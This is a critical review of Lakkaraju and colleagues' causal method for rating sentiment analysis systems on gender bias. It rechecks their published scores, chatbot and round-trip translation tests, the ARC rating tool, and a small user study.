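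### Which ratings survive the checks

Correcting TextBlob and DistilBERT to 0 in groups 2 and 4 changes the order on original output to TextBlob and DistilBERT, then the GRU network, the random system and the system that favours women. The GRU network and the random system both move from 1 to 2 in those groups.

One of the GRU network's two undefined estimates on discretized output, the one for group 2, is also a mistake. The printed average went from 0.01 to 0, a change of 100%, which would put the GRU network below the system that favours women and give it a 2. The estimate for group 4 is correctly undefined, because the network's average for negative words in one dataset went from 0 to 0.03, but a shift of 0.03 hardly deserves the worst rating.

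The table shows the average group ratings before and after these corrections, using the original way of splitting the list.

| System | Original output, published | Original output, corrected | Discretized output, published | Discretized output, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBlob | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DistilBERT | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GRU network | 1.17 | 1.50 | 2.17 | 2.00 |
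| Random | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Favours women | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The GRU network's corrected average of 1.5 rounds up to 2, the same as its rating on discretized output, so the reported effect of discretizing disappears. If tied scores count only once, as they seem to in the follow-up study, the averages are 1.00 and 1.83 and the effect reappears. The finding is too fragile to rely on because it depends on how ties are counted.

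TextBlob and DistilBERT are rated 1, and the system that favours women is rated 3, under both ways of splitting. The random system's rating of 2 is less certain, because its average on discretized output drops to 1.5 if ties count once. DistilBERT's rating comes from an easy test, because words like "grim" and "happy" push its scores to the ends of the scale, where a preference for one gender can barely change them.

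## Tests on chatbot conversations and translated text, and the later rating tool

The original test sentences are short, artificial and built around a few strong emotion words. In their follow-up study, Lakkaraju and colleagues list three limitations of the first paper: it used only synthetic sentences, did not connect the ratings to what people perceive, and did not cover systems made of several parts. They therefore added chatbot conversations, sentiment labels from human annotators, and a translation step before scoring.

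### The two chatbot datasets

ALLURE is a chatbot that teaches people to solve part of a Rubik's Cube. Nine men, eight women and one person who did not give a gender used it, producing 3,543 rows of user and chatbot messages. The researchers left out the last person's conversation.

Unibot answers students' questions about housing, dining, application fees and similar matters at the University of South Carolina. The Unibot dataset has 1,517 rows from 31 graduate students in a research lab, whose gender the researchers did not know.

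To indicate gender to the sentiment systems, the researchers added "Hey boy", "Hey girl" or just "Hey" to each user message. In ALLURE, this tag matched the gender the user had stated. In Unibot, the researchers chose one tag for each conversation and added it to every user message. Ten conversations got "Hey girl", some got "Hey boy", and the rest got "Hey".

The chatbots' own messages got no tag. The published word counts for ALLURE show this, since the tags raise the average user message from about 1.5 words to 3.5 but leave the average chatbot message at 12.8.

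The table shows the weighted rejection scores, including those of the human labels.

| System | ALLURE, user messages | ALLURE, chatbot messages | Unibot, user messages | Unibot, chatbot messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBlob | 0 | 0 | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| DistilBERT | 0.6 | 0 | 5.9 | 1.3 |
| GRU network | 2.4 | 0 | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| Favours women | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Random | 2.4 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |
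| Human labels | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Does real text reveal more bias?

TextBlob and DistilBERT scored 0 on the synthetic sentences in groups 1 and 3, but 5.9 on Unibot's user messages. Lakkaraju and colleagues conclude that sentiment analysis systems show more statistical bias on human-generated text than on synthetic text. They also find more bias in Unibot than in ALLURE, and suggest that Unibot's more varied vocabulary may be one reason.

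Part of the gap between the two chatbots' scores comes from the number of comparisons. ALLURE has only men and women to compare, so its maximum score is 2.4. Unibot has three groups, which allows three comparisons and raises the maximum to 7.2. The system that favours women is equally biased on both datasets, but it scores 2.4 on ALLURE and 4.6 on Unibot.

A more serious problem is that each Unibot conversation has only one tag. Suppose the students in the "Hey girl" conversations asked about dining, and those in the "Hey boy" conversations complained about fees. A system that ignored the tags would still give the two groups different average scores. The t-test can't separate the effect of the tag from the effect of the topic.

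TextBlob's results suggest that this happened. It showed no gender difference on the original test sentences, which also contained "boy" and "girl", so those words do not seem to affect its score. Its 5.9 on Unibot must then come from the rest of the messages.

The chatbot messages provide an accidental control. They have no tag, so a sentiment system that reads only the text has no sign of gender to respond to. But the GRU network scored 5.9 on them, more than on the tagged user messages, and TextBlob scored 4.6. These scores can only reflect differences in what the chatbot wrote in different conversations, or chance. (The system that favours women also scored 4.6, so the researchers must have given it the conversation's gender label directly.)

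The t-test also treats every message as an independent observation, but messages in one conversation share a subject and a writer. The researchers assigned tags to only 31 conversations. Treating hundreds of related messages as independent makes chance differences look more significant than they are.

A clean test would score each user message three times, once with each tag, and compare the three scores. Because the content would be identical, any consistent difference would come from the tag. This would need no new conversations. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's paired test of 2018 worked in much the same way.

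The best evidence of gender bias in either dataset is the GRU network's result on ALLURE. Its t-value is 3.52 on user messages, which have tags, but only 0.72 on chatbot messages, which do not. The tag is a plausible cause, because the users typed one or two words at a time and the researchers saw little difference between the men's and women's vocabulary. However, the messages came from different people, so differences in what they wrote could also have contributed.

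The Unibot scores also show the effect of counting differences while ignoring their size. TextBlob and DistilBERT got a rating of 3 on user messages, while the system that gives women +1 and everyone else −1 got a 2. That system treats men and people of unspecified gender alike, so only two of its three comparisons can produce a rejection, whereas TextBlob and DistilBERT had some rejections in all three.

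### The human labels

Three people labelled each text as negative, neutral or positive, and the majority label was used. They agreed on 97% of the ALLURE texts, 85% of the Unibot texts and 76% of the synthetic sentences. According to the study's supplement, the three were volunteers and also co-authors: an undergraduate, a graduate student and a professor. Their labels are weak evidence of what the public perceives, since they knew what the study was about.

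The human labels scored 0 for statistical bias on every dataset, but this score is less informative for the chatbot conversations. The supplement reports t-values of exactly 0 on the translated conversations because the average label was the same for every gender. Conversations on different subjects are unlikely to have identical averages unless the annotators gave almost every message the same label, presumably neutral. A program that returned "neutral" for every text would also score 0.

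Lakkaraju and colleagues also report confounding bias in the human labels on the synthetic sentences, but their estimates of 83% in group 2 and 80% in group 4 come from the faulty adjusted averages described earlier. Lakkaraju's 2026 defence slides repeat the finding of no statistical bias, but their summary of the human labels omits the confounding bias.

### Round-trip translation

The third addition was a combined system, in which the researchers used Google Translate to turn each text into Spanish or Danish and back into English before giving it to the sentiment systems. Lakkaraju and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard that found round-trip translation can reduce bias in sentiment analysis.

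#### The 68% reduction

The follow-up study's abstract reports that round-trip translation reduced bias by up to 68% on human-generated text. This figure is the GRU network's drop from 5.9 to 1.9 on Unibot's chatbot messages after translation through Danish. Those messages have no gender tag, so the drop can't be a reduction in gender bias. More likely, translation changed the wording in a way that made the conversations more alike.

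On the tagged user messages, the GRU network's score stayed at 4.6 after translation in both languages. Across the two languages, the scores of TextBlob, DistilBERT and the GRU network fell seven times on Unibot. Five of these reductions were on chatbot messages, and the other two were TextBlob's, both from 5.9 to 4.6.

For ALLURE, the researchers report that translation through Spanish increased the bias of DistilBERT and the GRU network on user messages. Their table gives scores of 4.2 and 2.9, but a score based on one comparison can't exceed 2.4. In the supplement, the t-value stays at 1.33 for DistilBERT and moves from 3.52 to 3.50 for the GRU network, so the reported increase is probably a mistake in the table.

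#### The increase on synthetic sentences

On synthetic sentences, translation appeared to increase bias, which the abstract calls "a surprising turn". The table shows weighted rejection scores for group 1 and deconfounding impact estimates, in per cent, for group 2.

| System | Group 1, untranslated | Group 1, Danish | Group 1, Spanish | Group 2, untranslated | Group 2, Danish | Group 2, Spanish |
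|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBlob | 0 | 0 | 2.6 | 76 | 11 | 29 |
| DistilBERT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 84 | 84 | 78 |
| GRU network | 0.6 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 43 | 400 | 117 |
| Random | 1.9 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 71 | 33 | 122 |
| Favours women | 23 | 23 | 23 | 128.5 | 128.5 | 128.5 |

The GRU network's increase from 43% to 400% comes from a small change in the average, which moved from −0.02 to 0.06 after backdoor adjustment, a shift of 0.08 on a scale two units wide. The percentage is large because the unadjusted average is close to zero.

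The random system ignores the text, so translation can't change its bias. Its group 2 estimate still fell from 71% to 33% with Danish and rose to 122% with Spanish. Differences of that size between two columns are therefore weak evidence that translation changed a system's bias. In group 1, the GRU network's 5.8 is higher than the roughly 4 points a noisy system would get by chance, but none of its comparisons passed the strictest cut-off.

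TextBlob's confounding bias rose slightly, from 0 to 11% or 29%. The researchers mention it as an exception because its bias appeared to fall, but the original figure of 76% was an error and should have been 0. The Danish translation also seems to have removed some of the sentiment. After it, TextBlob's average for sentences with "grim" is 0, or neutral, perhaps because the translator replaced "grim" with a word missing from TextBlob's list.

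TextBlob's group 1 score of 2.6 with Spanish comes entirely from the dataset with only "grim", where men and women have the same average but people of unspecified gender have a different one. TextBlob always gives the same words the same score, so the translator must have worded some sentences differently. Any such bias would come from using TextBlob with the translator, since TextBlob alone scores 0. However, the t-value is only 1.52, so a few odd translations could explain the difference.

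In 2018, Srivastava and Rossi had rules for combining the labels of two services, but the newer scores have no such rules. In a 2025 paper for the doctoral consortium of IJCAI, a major AI conference, Lakkaraju acknowledges that the translation study established no formal relationship between the components' scores and the score of the combined system. He suggests looking for a bound, such as the highest or lowest score among the components. Until someone finds one, testers have to check each combination separately.

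### ARC and its revised measures

The IJCAI paper also proposes ARC (AI Rating through Causality), which extends the method to other kinds of AI. *ARC*, a demonstration paper by Lakkaraju, Valluru and colleagues, presents it as a web tool. Lakkaraju's slides list the paper in the proceedings of the ACM Web Conference 2026 and an earlier version at an IJCAI workshop in 2025.

A user of ARC picks a task, a dataset, the protected attributes, the models and the measures, and the tool returns raw scores and ratings. The built-in tasks are sentiment analysis, credit risk classification, recommending teams of researchers for funding calls, and forecasting stock prices. Users can also upload their own data.

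ARC keeps the weighted rejection score and the step that sorts systems into levels. It changes how the tester measures confounding and adds two kinds of measure.

#### A new measure of confounding

ARC measures confounding as described in Lakkaraju's July 2025 slides, by the effect of switching from one input to another, adjusted with propensity score matching. For continuous inputs, it uses G-computation, which fits a model of the output, predicts every case's output under each input value, and averages the predictions.

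In *On Creating a Causally Grounded Usable Rating Method for Assessing the Robustness*, Lakkaraju, Kaur and colleagues (2025) attribute the change to the original method's use of linear regression, which they write can miss non-linear relationships and leave some confounding in place. Linear regression does not explain the faulty averages for DistilBERT, because an ordinary regression would reproduce scores of exactly −1 and +1.

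Their new formula is

impact estimate = 100 × | |effect before matching| − |effect after matching| |

The new measure no longer divides by anything, so an average near zero can't inflate the result. In the earlier example, two systems both add 0.2 for women but respond differently to emotion words. The old measure gave them 8% and 267%. Confounding shifts the effect by 0.11 in both systems, so both score 11 under the new measure.

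The result is no longer a percentage, although it still has a per cent sign in the paper. For stock forecasts, where the errors are in dollars, the average estimates range from 523 to 2,678.

The formula also ignores the sign of each effect. In the tutoring example, the apparent effect was −13 points and the true effect was +5, so confounding had shifted the estimate by 18 points. The formula uses 13 and 5, which gives a difference of only 8. If the apparent effect had been −5, the formula would give 0 even though confounding had reversed the sign. A later paper from the group, on combined systems, avoids this problem by subtracting the effects before taking the absolute value.

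#### Perturbations and accuracy

The average perturbation effect measures how much a change to the input changes the output. In stock forecasting, the researchers replace some prices with zeros, half values or blanks, and a small effect is good because the forecast is stable. In sentiment analysis, the input is the emotion word, and a small effect is bad because a system that barely responds to that word is useless.

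ARC also reports accuracy, which the original method did not measure, and plots it against robustness. The plot shows the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on one measure without doing worse on the other.

Lakkaraju and colleagues report that TextBlob and NRCLex, another tool that looks words up in a list, were the least biased of the sentiment analysis systems they compared. The only others were the biased and random reference systems, which are easy to beat, so the result is little evidence of how TextBlob and NRCLex would compare with commercial services or neural networks.

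### Choosing a translator and a sentiment system together

In *Rating Composite AI Models for Robustness Through Probabilistic Planning* (June 2026), Lakkaraju, Patra and colleagues used the two chatbot datasets again. They trained a program to choose a translation step (Spanish, Danish or none) and then a sentiment system. The program tries combinations on random batches of messages and learns which earn the highest reward. A higher weighted rejection score or a higher cost for any step lowers the reward. For ALLURE, a higher confounding measure also lowers it.

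TextBlob without translation was the top choice on both datasets. On ALLURE, the program trained to minimise the weighted rejection score chose it 93% of the time.

The reward makes this outcome likely. It includes a penalty of 0.5 for translation and 0.1 for a sentiment system, in the same units as the weighted rejection score, so translation is worthwhile only if it lowers that score considerably. The researchers also gave no weight to the effect of the input on the output in these two tasks, so a sentiment system that called every message neutral would do as well as possible. TextBlob may come close to that on ALLURE, where its t-value for the short user messages is exactly 0.

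The treatment of confounding is also hard to follow. The 2023 study says that neither chatbot dataset has a confounder, while the 2026 paper treats gender as one in ALLURE. The 2026 paper measures the effect of the conversation number. But each conversation has one user with one gender, so the data can't show how the same conversation would score with a user of another gender, and any adjustment has to rely on a model's estimate.

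### Can people use the ratings?

To test whether ratings help people compare systems, Lakkaraju and colleagues asked 26 people from universities and industry to compare stock forecasting models. Participants first saw graphs of each model's errors and ranked the models themselves. They then saw a ranking based on the method's ratings and scored how difficult it was to compare the models using that ranking, from 1 (most difficult) to 5 (easiest).

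| What participants compared | Ease with graphs | Ease with the method's ranking | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 2.54 | 2.92 | 0.12 |
| Robustness to prices set to zero | 2.70 | 3.23 | 0.030 |
| Robustness to halved prices | 2.65 | 3.07 | 0.059 |

The researchers used a significance threshold of 0.1 and concluded that the rankings made robustness easier to compare, but not fairness. At the more common threshold of 0.05, only the first robustness result is significant. The p-values are consistent with a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement. A two-sided test would roughly double them.

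Fairness is the part closest to the sentiment ratings, because it uses the weighted rejection score. The study provides little evidence that ratings make bias easier to compare. Participants reported how difficult the task felt, but the study did not test whether they chose better models. Everyone saw the graphs first, so some of the improvement could come from practice.

Participants' rankings agreed closely with the method's for prices set to zero (a correlation of 0.91) and reasonably well for fairness (0.73), but hardly at all for halved prices (0.14). The researchers think halved prices are harder to notice. They call the study preliminary and plan a larger one.

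### Large language models

In the 2025 study, the group rated two large language models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Microsoft's Phi-3, on stock forecasts rather than sentiment analysis. None of the sentiment systems in the ARC demonstration or the June 2026 paper is a large language model, although Lakkaraju promises "particular attention" to such models in his dissertation abstract. His slides describe a 2023 study of financial advice in which ChatGPT and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, gave inconsistent recommendations to different demographic groups.

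The original test would need little change to cover language models. A tester could ask a model to score each sentence from −1 to 1 and compute the weighted rejection score as before. But a language model can give the same sentence different scores on different runs, which can hide a small bias or cause rejections by chance. The tester would need to average several scores for each sentence and compare sentences that differ only in the person mentioned.
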